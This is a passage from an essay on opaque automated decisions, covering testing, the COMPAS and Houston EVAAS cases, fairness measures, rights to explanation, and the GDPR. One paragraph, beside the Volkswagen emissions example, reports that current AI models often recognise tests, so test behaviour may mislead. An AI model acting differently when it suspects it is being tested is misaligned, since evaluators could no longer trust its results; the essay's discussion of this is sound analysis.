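These sources also need support. Nobody should trust a simulation of neighbourhood segregation if a faulty random number generator set its starting positions. Durán and Formanek therefore ask for a chain of reliable processes, but admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. For the lender, it extends at least to the people who recorded which borrowers defaulted.

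According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), reliability also gives only defeasible reasons to act on an output, meaning that further evidence can overturn them. If the applicant proves that the missed payments belong to somebody else, the network's good record no longer supports the refusal.

A high test score is not enough to make a system reliable. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals by their facial features. It scored about 95% on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had probably found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that this still doesn't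 justify believing that a particular person is a criminal. On this account, trust in a system depends on sound scientific practice and scrutiny by a wider community as well as on technical performance.

*Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, asks whether people board planes because they understand the physics or because flying has a strong safety record. Most passengers surely rely on the record. But aircraft engineers do understand the physics, and investigators usually find out why a plane crashed, which helps explain why the record is so good. There may be no experts who understand the loan network or can find out why it made a mistake.

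### A proof that a computer can check

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that an AI model had found. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". It held that, for some constant c > 0, every method of solving the problem needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's method is

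2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

where O allows for a constant multiplier. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn however small c is. The hypothesis is therefore false.

People can know that a theorem is true without understanding its proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, and the paper's web page is labeled "Human understanding: some parts". Both companies also supplied a proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. A theorem in Lean is a precise formula, and a small program checks that every step of the proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on how often the model has been right before.

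People still have to read the theorem itself. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) warns that someone may mistranslate a theorem into Lean, so that the program verifies a different theorem. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper does, but that bound still refutes the hypothesis.

Even a human can check a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student checking every step of a manuscript by Johan Håstad, then being unable to explain the intuition behind the proof when his adviser asked. Simpler proofs of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came only after the original had been checked. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026)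 reported another a month later.

The judge read a COMPAS risk score before sentencing Eric Loomis. A cryptographic proof could establish that the program had calculated the score correctly from his file, but it couldn't verify the prediction, because no rules determine from the file whether Loomis will commit another crime. Waiting to see whether he does wouldn't verify the prediction either. If a defendant with a predicted risk of 30% reoffends, the prediction may still have been right, because it implies that about three in ten such defendants will.

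A proof contains the evidence for its conclusion, but the evidence for a risk score is how well the program scored other people. That evidence supports the next score only if the outcomes are known, circumstances stay much the same, people agree on how to measure success, the operator learns of its mistakes, and the testers are independent. The program's record can look excellent even when any one of these conditions fails.

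### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Chesterman considers automated screening most effective for questions on which most people would agree, such as whether an email is spam or a payment is fraudulent. Problems arise with contested categories such as fairness, and with predictions of how a particular person will behave.

Unexplained sentencing decisions are hard to justify by testing. Researchers test COMPAS on the Broward County records, which show whether a defendant reoffended within two years. Such records miss crimes the police never learned of, and they probably overstate differences in reoffending between heavily and lightly patrolled neighbourhoods. They also cannot show what a defendant who spent those two years in prison would have done outside. Even a complete record could test only the prediction, not whether six years was the right sentence for Loomis, which is a judgment about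 what he deserved and what the public needed.

### A pneumonia model that would have changed its own results

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in the United States in the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, in randomly chosen pairs of one patient who had died and one who had survived, the network gave the higher risk to the patient who had died in 86% of pairs, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

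They did so because a less accurate system, which learned readable rules, had produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the hospitals' files because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct it for asthma, but could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective, for the same reason.

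A test on old files would not have revealed the problem. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 20% would die at home. A network that puts their risk at 5% matches the files perfectly. If the hospital relies on that prediction and sends them home, 20% of them die and the prediction is wrong. Caruana makes this point in his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), about a model that had learned the asthma pattern and several like it. Learning these patterns improved the model's score on the test data. The model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen under current treatment, but it needs repair before doctors use it to choose a treatment.

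A defender of testing can reply that the researchers should test the network's use as well as its predictions, by randomly assigning patients to its advice or to ordinary care. Such a trial could expose the error, but perhaps not clearly. If it had 2,000 patients and 4% of them had asthma, each half would include about 40 patients with asthma. At the death rates above, two of them would die under ordinary care and eight under the network's advice. Six of those deaths would be unnecessary, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time, so the researchers might well dismiss it.

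Reading the model is much safer when possible. Caruana and colleagues later trained an interpretable model on one of the original datasets, of 14,199 patients. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they compared, and a doctor could see the asthma effect in the model and remove it. The model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the researchers suspect has the same cause. But a doctor can remove only the patterns that look wrong, so a hospital would still need the trial.

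Circumstances also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) examines medical systems that developers update as the patient population changes, so a system's track record may come from an earlier version than the one in use. The paper also objects to the rule that when a doctor and a system disagree, the more reliable of the two should prevail. Reliability can be measured at different levels, and which of the two is more reliable may depend on the level. For instance, a system might be more reliable than doctors on average but less reliable than a particular specialist on patients with a rare condition.

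### Mistakes that the lender never hears about

A spam filter improves because users report its mistakes. A lender finds out about wrongful approvals when borrowers default, but it doesn't find out about wrongful refusals.

Suppose the network assigns a 12% risk of default to 1,000 applicants with short credit histories, when their true risk is 6%. The lender's limit is 10%, so it refuses them all and never sees whether they would have repaid. Retraining the network does not correct the error, because the data covers only past borrowers. The lender could detect the error by approving 200 of these applicants at random. About 12 would default, rather than the 24 or so implied by the network's estimate.

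A bank can afford this experiment, but a court would find it much harder to justify, because it would have to release defendants whom the program rates as dangerous and see how many commit crimes.

### COMPAS and the choice of measure

A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the defendants given a 30% risk of reoffending do reoffend. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Calibration is attractive because a judge can take a calibrated number at face value. But a calibrated score can be useless. If 45% of a county's defendants reoffend, a program that gives every defendant a risk of 45% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a judge tell them apart.

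Different measures can also conflict. In 2016, ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated white defendants low risk nearly twice as often as black defendants. The developer, then called Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, because about the same share of those rated high risk in each group went on to reoffend. Other researchers found that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

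Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed the Broward County records of 6,150 defendants and showed that both sides' figures could be correct. The proof needs four quantities, in which "positive" means a high-risk rating:

- p, the base rate: the share of a group that reoffends
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of high-risk ratings that turn out to be right
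- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of people who do not reoffend but get a high-risk rating anyway
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of people who reoffend after a low-risk rating, out of all who reoffend

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program gives a high-risk rating to (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each of these correct ratings there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong ratings by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

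FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A reoffends and only 30% of group B does:

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend after a high-risk rating | 300 | 180 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Do not reoffend, despite a high-risk rating | 200 | 120 |
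| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The developer can truthfully tell a court that, in both groups, 60% of its high-risk ratings are correct and it identifies 60% of reoffenders. Yet someone who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk rating in group A as in group B.

No adjustment can make all these measures equal when the base rates differ, unless the program produces no false positives. To lower group A's false positive rate to 17% and keep the PPV at 60%, the program would have to miss 74% of group A's reoffenders. If it still missed 40% with that lower false positive rate, 78% of high-risk ratings would be right in group A and 60% in group B, so a judge would have to interpret the same rating differently for each group.

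In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, this difference would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for black defendants, which raised their false positive rate further.

The effect of this gap depends on how a court uses the ratings. If judges gave three years for a high-risk rating and one year for a low-risk rating, people in group A who would never reoffend would serve about five and a half months more, on average, than such people in group B. If a high-risk rating led to help with housing or work instead, the gap would benefit those in group A. Chouldechova therefore treats fairness as a social and ethical concept, which statistics cannot settle. A legislature or a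 court has to decide which errors matter most before anyone can say whether the program passed its test.

### Systems that recognise a test

Developers benefit from good test results and can get them without lying. Durán notes that they can raise a system's measured accuracy by selecting the data and tuning the settings. A developer could also train 100 networks that are each 90% accurate, test them on 500 files, and report only the best result. If the networks' errors are unrelated, the best one will score about 93% by luck. An independent tester avoids this by keeping the test files secret and testing only the version that the lender intends to use.

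Volkswagen deceived independent regulators with software that recognised an emissions test and made the car run more cleanly than it did in normal driving. The regulators measured the test emissions correctly, but the same cars emitted more on the road. Chesterman adds that Uber designed a version of its app to identify users who seemed to be working for regulators and limit the evidence they could gather. Current AI models often identify their situation as a possible test, so their behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

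The remedy is to test systems in ordinary use. Regulators can drive the cars on public roads with measuring equipment attached. A tester can check the decisions that a lender sent to real applicants, or submit applications that the lender cannot distinguish from real ones.

### What a test record can do for the applicant

Suppose the lender's network meets all five conditions, and independent testers find that 95% of its decisions are right. This test record serves two of the five purposes of disclosure well. It shows how often the network errs, and it helps hold the lender accountable, because the lender has stated a standard that a regulator can enforce.

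A program's test record is less useful for detecting whether it decides on forbidden grounds, such as race. Chouldechova's identity shows that false positive rates can differ between groups even if the program treats people with the same risk identically. Equal error rates also do not prove that the program ignores race.

The test record is of little use to an applicant who wants to contest a refusal. The lender can tell every applicant that the network is right 95% of the time, including the one in twenty whose applications it gets wrong. An applicant's best argument is that the record does not cover their case. Someone who has just arrived from abroad, for instance, might show that the files used in testing included hardly anyone with a foreign credit history.

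The record, like an error profile, gives an applicant no help with what to change.

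## Decisions for which the affected person is owed reasons

A decision by a network that is right 95% of the time can wrong someone even when it is correct, if they aren't told the reasons for it. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, officers arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge, and a year later two men kill him before he has learned what it was. Even if K. was guilty and the court hardly ever condemned an innocent person, most readers would still think it should have told him what he had done.

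At least four arguments support this reaction. They differ on what the reasons must contain and who should receive them, so an explanation that is adequate under one may not be under another.

### Self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses Kafka's story to introduce an interest in "informed self-advocacy". This covers three abilities: influencing the rules one lives under, planning one's conduct around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. Josef K. had none of them. Vredenburgh reasons as follows:

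- People have a right to something if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and has a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
- Informed self-advocacy is such an interest wherever an institution has authority over people who cannot avoid it.
- Opacity threatens this interest, because people cannot plan around or contest rules they do not know.
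- Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do, at a tolerable cost.
- So people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

Private companies count as unavoidable if they control goods that people can hardly do without. A mortgage lender probably qualifies, unlike a film recommendation service. *The Right to Explanation* applies the argument equally to bureaucracies whose rules outsiders cannot discover, whether or not they use computers.

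Vredenburgh wants institutions to explain their rules and how those rules affect people in general, with free experts to help. This is difficult for a naturally opaque system, because nobody has written its rules down. A missed payment, for example, has no fixed effect in the loan network. The lender could report how much one raises the estimated risk on average, but someone who plans around that average could spend two years fixing the wrong thing.

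The premise about the burden of explaining is therefore the most doubtful. If the lender can give accurate explanations only by going back to a scorecard, the burden includes any loss of predictive accuracy, which may be small for loans and large for X-rays. In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reach a similar conclusion in a 2025 paper. They consider a general right to explanation often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to *No right to an explanation*, the research group MINT's summary of the paper.

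These objections are stronger against a right to reasons for every automated decision than against a right limited to decisions by institutions people cannot avoid. The difficulty of explaining a neural network is also a poor excuse for a lender that chose it over a readable model of similar accuracy.

### Control over one's own life

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that an opaque system can harm people even if it is accurate, fair and open to appeal:

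- People are autonomous to the extent that they can shape their lives by pursuing their goals through deliberate action.
- To do this, they need to know what affects life-changing decisions, such as who gets a job or a college place.
- A system is opaque to people to the extent that they cannot grasp what causes its outcomes, and therefore what would change them.
- So opaque systems that make life-changing decisions reduce people's autonomy.

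Vaassen imagines GOV-1, a program that uses a questionnaire to choose candidates for every government job. No team of people or other programs chooses better. Rejected applicants can ask for a separate review, and the government answers for any mistakes. Yet a student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to work for higher grades, spend a year abroad or keep a role in the student union. Vaassen adds that people are less responsible for missing a goal if they had no way of knowing how to reach it.

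This argument requires only that the student know the patterns that hold for most applicants, for instance that almost nobody gets a job without a degree. A pattern that raises a few people's chances by 0.02% is not worth knowing. Testers can look for the important patterns by experiment, so natural opacity is less of an obstacle here, provided the tests are reliable.

The argument is weaker when a decision depends on facts the person cannot change. Eric Loomis, the defendant in Wisconsin, could not change his age at first arrest. The argument also supports only a duty to state what caused the decision, so an employer could meet that duty by admitting that it used an indefensible rule.

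### The authority of public power

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, thinks people need to know whether those with power over them are using it properly. The argument has five steps:

1. Good aims are generally not enough to make power over others permissible. Those who hold it must also keep within set limits and procedures, and must have the right to exercise it.
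2. In a political community, that right comes from the authorisation of the people subject to the power.
3. People can set limits, enforce them and withhold authorisation only if they can tell how the powerful are behaving.
4. When a computer system shapes the decisions, people can tell this only if whoever uses the system can explain them.
5. So the powerful owe explanations, and they owe them to the community as well as to the person affected.

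To support the third step, Lazar imagines a state that always acts justifiably but whose citizens have no way to find out whether it does. It would be odd to call that state legitimate. Unlike the first two arguments, the last step implies that a defendant who doesn't care about the reasons cannot release the court from giving them.

The fourth step can be challenged, because a published error profile and a cryptographic proof could show citizens that a court's program makes few mistakes and applies one fixed rule to everybody, without explaining any decision. But Lazar also requires officials to ignore morally irrelevant differences between people. Testers know to check whether the program uses race or sex, but they could easily miss some other irrelevant fact that it has learned to use.

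Chesterman makes a narrower claim about courts and public bodies. Courts routinely give reasons. In common-law countries, the legal basis of a judgment is the part that binds lower courts, and appeal courts check the reasons for errors. Public bodies tend to give reasons only when asked, but their authority comes from democratic processes that opacity would frustrate. When an official cannot explain a decision, Chesterman thinks the effect is sometimes much the same as improperly handing it to someone else. A bank has no such public authority, so the argument gives a defendant a stronger claim to reasons than it gives a borrower who was refused a loan.

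### Accounting for the use of force

Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, police generally need "probable cause" to arrest someone or search a home. Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in a 2017 article that Chesterman cites, argues that this requires the police to account for their decisions and not simply rely on statistics. The phrase in the article's title is "plausible cause". Its argument is roughly this:

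- The state may use force against someone only if an official can account for doing so.
- The official must say why the observed facts suggest wrongdoing, so that a judge can examine the inference.
- An opaque prediction supplies a probability but no inference to examine.
- So the prediction does not justify a search by itself, however accurate it is.

Suppose a program selects 100 houses and police find drugs in 80 of them. A judge asked for the next warrant cannot tell from the 80% success rate why the program selected that house. If the program relied on the residents' religion, or their visits to a defence lawyer, the judge should refuse the warrant. The police also cannot tell the 20 innocent households why officers broke down their doors.

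Sniffer dogs are an awkward counterexample to this argument. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that an alert from a trained dog can establish probable cause if the dog has done well in reliable tests, even though dogs cannot give reasons. A defender can reply that everyone knows the dog is responding to the smell of drugs. By the same reasoning, an opaque network that recognises guns in X-rays of luggage would be acceptable, but one that predicts crime from a person's whole history would not, because nobody could say what in that history had led to the prediction.

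### State v. Loomis

In February 2013, someone fired a sawn-off shotgun twice at a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Nobody was hurt. Police chased the car Loomis was driving until it crashed, and prosecutors charged him with five offences. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to take them into account.

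Before sentencing, the judge received a report on Loomis with a COMPAS assessment attached. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of the assessment's scales, for pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor nevertheless cited them as factors in choosing the sentence.

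Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, the risk assessment, and Loomis's history, including his record under supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. The maximum for the two offences was seventeen and a half years.

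Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness testified that the judge could not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Judge Horne refused, saying the sentence would have been exactly the same without the scores.

The case then went to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, where Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways (*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, 2016).

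The defendant argued that he could not check the accuracy of his score because the formula was secret. The judge had not seen the formula either. The court answered that the defendant could check the information used to calculate the score, since the report listed 21 questions with his answers, including that he had been arrested 12 times. He could also argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong.

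Loomis also argued that the score described a group, not him. The court partly agreed, noting that someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision, would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. But it thought a judge who weighed the score with other evidence could still sentence the defendant as an individual.

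His remaining complaint was about the use of gender. The court rejected it, partly on the ground that including gender makes the scores more accurate.

The court upheld the sentence by 7 votes to 0, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), but it limited what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to give. A score may help a judge decide whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not settle the question. The judge must also state other factors that support the sentence independently. Every report that includes COMPAS scores must list these limits and warn the judge that:

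- the developer has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment
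- its developer intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, and complained that the court did not understand it. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused a brief from the developer.

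The warnings are useful, but a judge learns from them only that a score may be wrong, not by how much or in which direction. Horne had cited the score when he rejected probation, so the ruling also depends heavily on his assurance that the score had made no difference. Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, and Loomis left prison in August 2019 after serving the full six years.

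Writers on opaque AI often cite *Loomis*, but the case does not test the hardest problem, which is a system that people cannot follow even after it is disclosed. COMPAS was opaque because its formula was secret, and a court could have ordered the developer to disclose it. Courts might not even need the formula, since Abrahamson cites a study in which a model with only four inputs (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

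If the score had come from a neural network, disclosing the model would not have told Loomis why his score was high. The court's reasoning could still have applied, because he could have checked his 21 answers and the judge could have given other reasons for the sentence. The ruling suggests that Wisconsin's judges could consider a score that stays opaque even when the model is disclosed, but the court did not have to decide that.

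### The Houston teachers

Secrecy mattered more in a Texas case. In the 2011–12 school year, Houston's school district began rating teachers with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference is likely to vary by chance. Teachers with a result below −2 received the lowest of five ratings.

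Suppose a teacher's students fell 3 points short of the average. With a standard error of 1.4, the teacher's score would be −3 / 1.4 = −2.14, which gets the lowest rating, but with a standard error of 1.6 it would be −1.88, which gets the next rating up. If the chance errors follow a bell curve, about 23 in every 1,000 exactly average teachers would get the lowest rating in any given year.

In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Over the next few years it reported that 20% to 25% of teachers with that rating had left each year.

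The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. SAS would not reveal its method even to the district, which never audited the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could occur but said it would not recalculate an individual teacher's score, because that would mean paying for the whole analysis again and might change everyone else's score.

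The court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the samples no longer existed and the controllers could not have them tested independently. The Houston court thought that teachers likewise needed an opportunity to test their scores. SAS could keep its trade secrets, but the district could not use a secret algorithm to make high-stakes decisions if this denied teachers due process.

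The ruling allowed the teachers' claim to go forward, but the two sides settled before it was finally decided. *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017) reprints the union's announcement of the settlement's main term, under which the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores for as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. The district also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to a press release from the AFT, the national teachers' union.

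The Houston case differs from *Loomis* mainly in how much depended on the score. Loomis's judge had given other reasons for the sentence, whereas the Houston district had made low scores a reason for dismissal. Like *Loomis*, though, the case does not test natural opacity, because the court used "accurate" to mean calculated correctly, by SAS's own method and from the right data. If SAS had published a neural network and all its data, a teacher could have rerun it, confirmed the −2.14 and had no further complaint on this ground, even without learning what to do differently in the classroom.

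The court rejected the claims that might have helped teachers plan. It held that the scores were rational enough to satisfy the Constitution, which lets governments use imprecise methods. It also held that the rules were not too vague, because teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score and had general information about how EVAAS worked. In Vredenburgh's terms, the ruling protected teachers' ability to contest mistakes but not their ability to plan.

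### People are opaque too

During the *Loomis* appeal, the state's lawyer said that nobody knows what goes on in a judge's head, and that it is "a black box, too". This is the most serious objection to all four arguments. Zerilli and others (2019), whose work Vaassen discusses, argue that people and bureaucracies can be as complex and mysterious as algorithms. A hiring committee that rejects someone might say that the references were unconvincing, but nobody asks it to describe what happened in its members' brains.

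Zerilli and others conclude that regulators should not demand more from machines than from people. They think a machine's explanation should be like one a person would give, stating, for example, how much each factor counted or what would have changed the result. A car insurer might tell a driver that driving less at night would have earned the cheapest rate. Post-hoc methods can already produce such explanations, though not always reliably.

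Juries convict people without giving reasons, which seems to support the objection, but their verdicts come with safeguards that a neural network's risk score lacks. Chesterman points out that a judge guides the jury and can often set aside a verdict that no reasonable jury could have reached, although an American judge cannot overturn an acquittal. The defendant has also heard the evidence and had a chance to answer it, and knows what question the jury had to decide, so can usually work out what the jurors must have believed. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights did not require jurors to give reasons, but it held that the accused must be able to understand the verdict, and that the vague questions put to this jury had made that impossible.

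Even when people give reasons, the reasons may be wrong. In a study published in 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

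In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an experiment on what they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. People noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of 354 such trials. The figure rises to about 26% if it includes those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Many of the rest explained a choice they had not made. One person claimed to have chosen a woman because of her earrings, although the woman they had chosen wore none.

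These were quick choices about things that hardly mattered, and a judge who has spent days on a case may well have better insight into the reasons for the sentence. But Zerilli and others cite a 2018 review which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways, even when they try hard to be impartial.

The experiments also cast doubt on Judge Horne's statement that Loomis's sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. That was a claim about his own thinking, much like the shoppers' claim that position had not mattered. Nobody could test it by having him decide the sentence again without having seen the score.

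### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Vaassen replies that the autonomy argument holds people and machines to the same standard. A committee that never says what it wants from candidates prevents them from planning just as GOV-1 does, so it owes them the same information. Vredenburgh's argument also applies to both people and machines. The objection that human decisions are also opaque therefore counts mainly against demands to see a machine's inner workings, which neither argument makes.

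Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a double standard under which algorithms should sometimes be more transparent than people. The strongest reason for this may be scale. Lazar observes that the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. A prejudiced loan officer affects one branch, and a refused applicant can try another bank. But if all the banks buy the same network, they may all refuse the applicant for the same undiscovered reason.

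Zerilli and others answer that a supreme court also affects millions of people, and that high stakes call for more transparency whoever is deciding. That seems right in principle, but in practice it would still require more transparency from a company whose network decides for fifty banks than from a loan officer in one of them. Zerilli and others also accept that a stricter standard might be justified if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people.

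Familiarity is another reason to treat human and automated decisions differently. Lawyers know that officials can be tired, prejudiced or in a hurry, so they know what to ask about. They would be less likely to ask whether a hospital's network had learned that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

### Reasons that bind

A judge's reasons can be valuable as a justification even if they do not report what caused the decision. Once a judge writes that repeated failures on probation justify prison, the next defendant's lawyer knows what to argue about, and an appeal court has something to examine. The Wisconsin Supreme Court treats a sentence as a misuse of discretion if it lacks "an explained judicial reasoning process". On appeal, judges check whether the stated factors are lawful, supported by the record and relevant to the sentence. They can do this without knowing what happened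 in the trial judge's brain.

This is why the stockings experiment is less damaging to courts than it first appears. Suppose a shopper had to defend the choice on appeal and said that the pair on the right had a finer knit. The appeal court would examine the four pairs, find them identical and reject the reason, without needing to know what had influenced the shopper.

But this protection has gaps. A judge who gives someone a longer sentence because of race can leave that out of the written reasons and cite previous convictions instead, and if the convictions are real, the sentence may well survive an appeal. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth, so an important part of the reasoning often goes unreviewed. Finding a hidden motive usually requires comparing many sentences, much as auditors compare a network's results across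 groups.

### Reasons that a machine writes

If a judge's reasons need not describe the cause of a decision, perhaps a machine's need not either. Chesterman describes a 2017 pilot in the Wujiang District of Suzhou, China, in which court software generated proposed grounds of decision and a sentence for the defendant at one click. A lender could likewise have a language model write that it refused an applicant because of two missed payments in the past year. On this view, the explanation could be acceptable even if the network that made the decision had calculated it in some other way.

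The lender would, however, have to be bound by the reasons the model wrote. If the lender approved someone else with two missed payments in the past year, it would have to identify a relevant difference or reconsider the refusal. It could check its reasons far more thoroughly than a court can, by running the network on every past file that fits them. If the network approves 40% of applicants with two missed payments in the past year, those missed payments are at best an incomplete reason for the refusal.

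If the lender stood by its reasons, each one would become a rule, and the lender would have to override the network whenever it broke one. After enough refusals, the published reasons would amount to something like a scorecard, and the lender would have given up whatever accuracy came from patterns it could not put into words. It would therefore lose about as much accuracy as it would by using an interpretable model. Reasons that did not bind the lender would not reduce accuracy, but they would give the applicant very little.

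Machine-written reasons are easier to produce than a judge's. Judges sometimes change their intended result because they cannot write a convincing opinion for it. A language model can usually write a plausible case for either side. A court could test for this by asking the model to justify both a prison sentence and probation on the same file. If experienced lawyers found both equally convincing, a good written justification would be no evidence that the sentence was right.

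People may not notice an empty reason, at least when little is at stake. In a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, 60% of people let someone with five pages go ahead of them at a photocopier when given no reason. When the person asking added only that they had to make copies, 93% agreed. With twenty pages, the empty reason made no difference, and 24% agreed either way. A defendant facing prison has a strong incentive to look closely at the reasons, but a busy judge reviewing the hundredth draft of the month has less incentive to do so.

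An appeal also needs someone who can change the decision and who will have to apply the corrected reasons in later cases. A judge who checks machine-drafted reasons against the evidence, rejects the bad ones and adopts the rest can fill this role. If the judge signs them unread, the defendant has written reasons to appeal against, but nobody has yet considered whether they justify the sentence.

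## What the law requires when a decision is hard to explain

Some laws require an organisation to disclose facts about its system, others require it to explain a decision, such as a refused loan, to the person affected, and a few forbid it from letting a system decide alone. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does all three, although lawyers argued for years about whether it required explanations.

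### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

There are three exceptions. A system may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person bring in a human, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

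Data protection authorities interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR strictly in their 2017 guidelines, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining automated decision-making*. They said the article still applies if a human approves every score without reviewing it. They also read the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can violate it even if nobody has objected.

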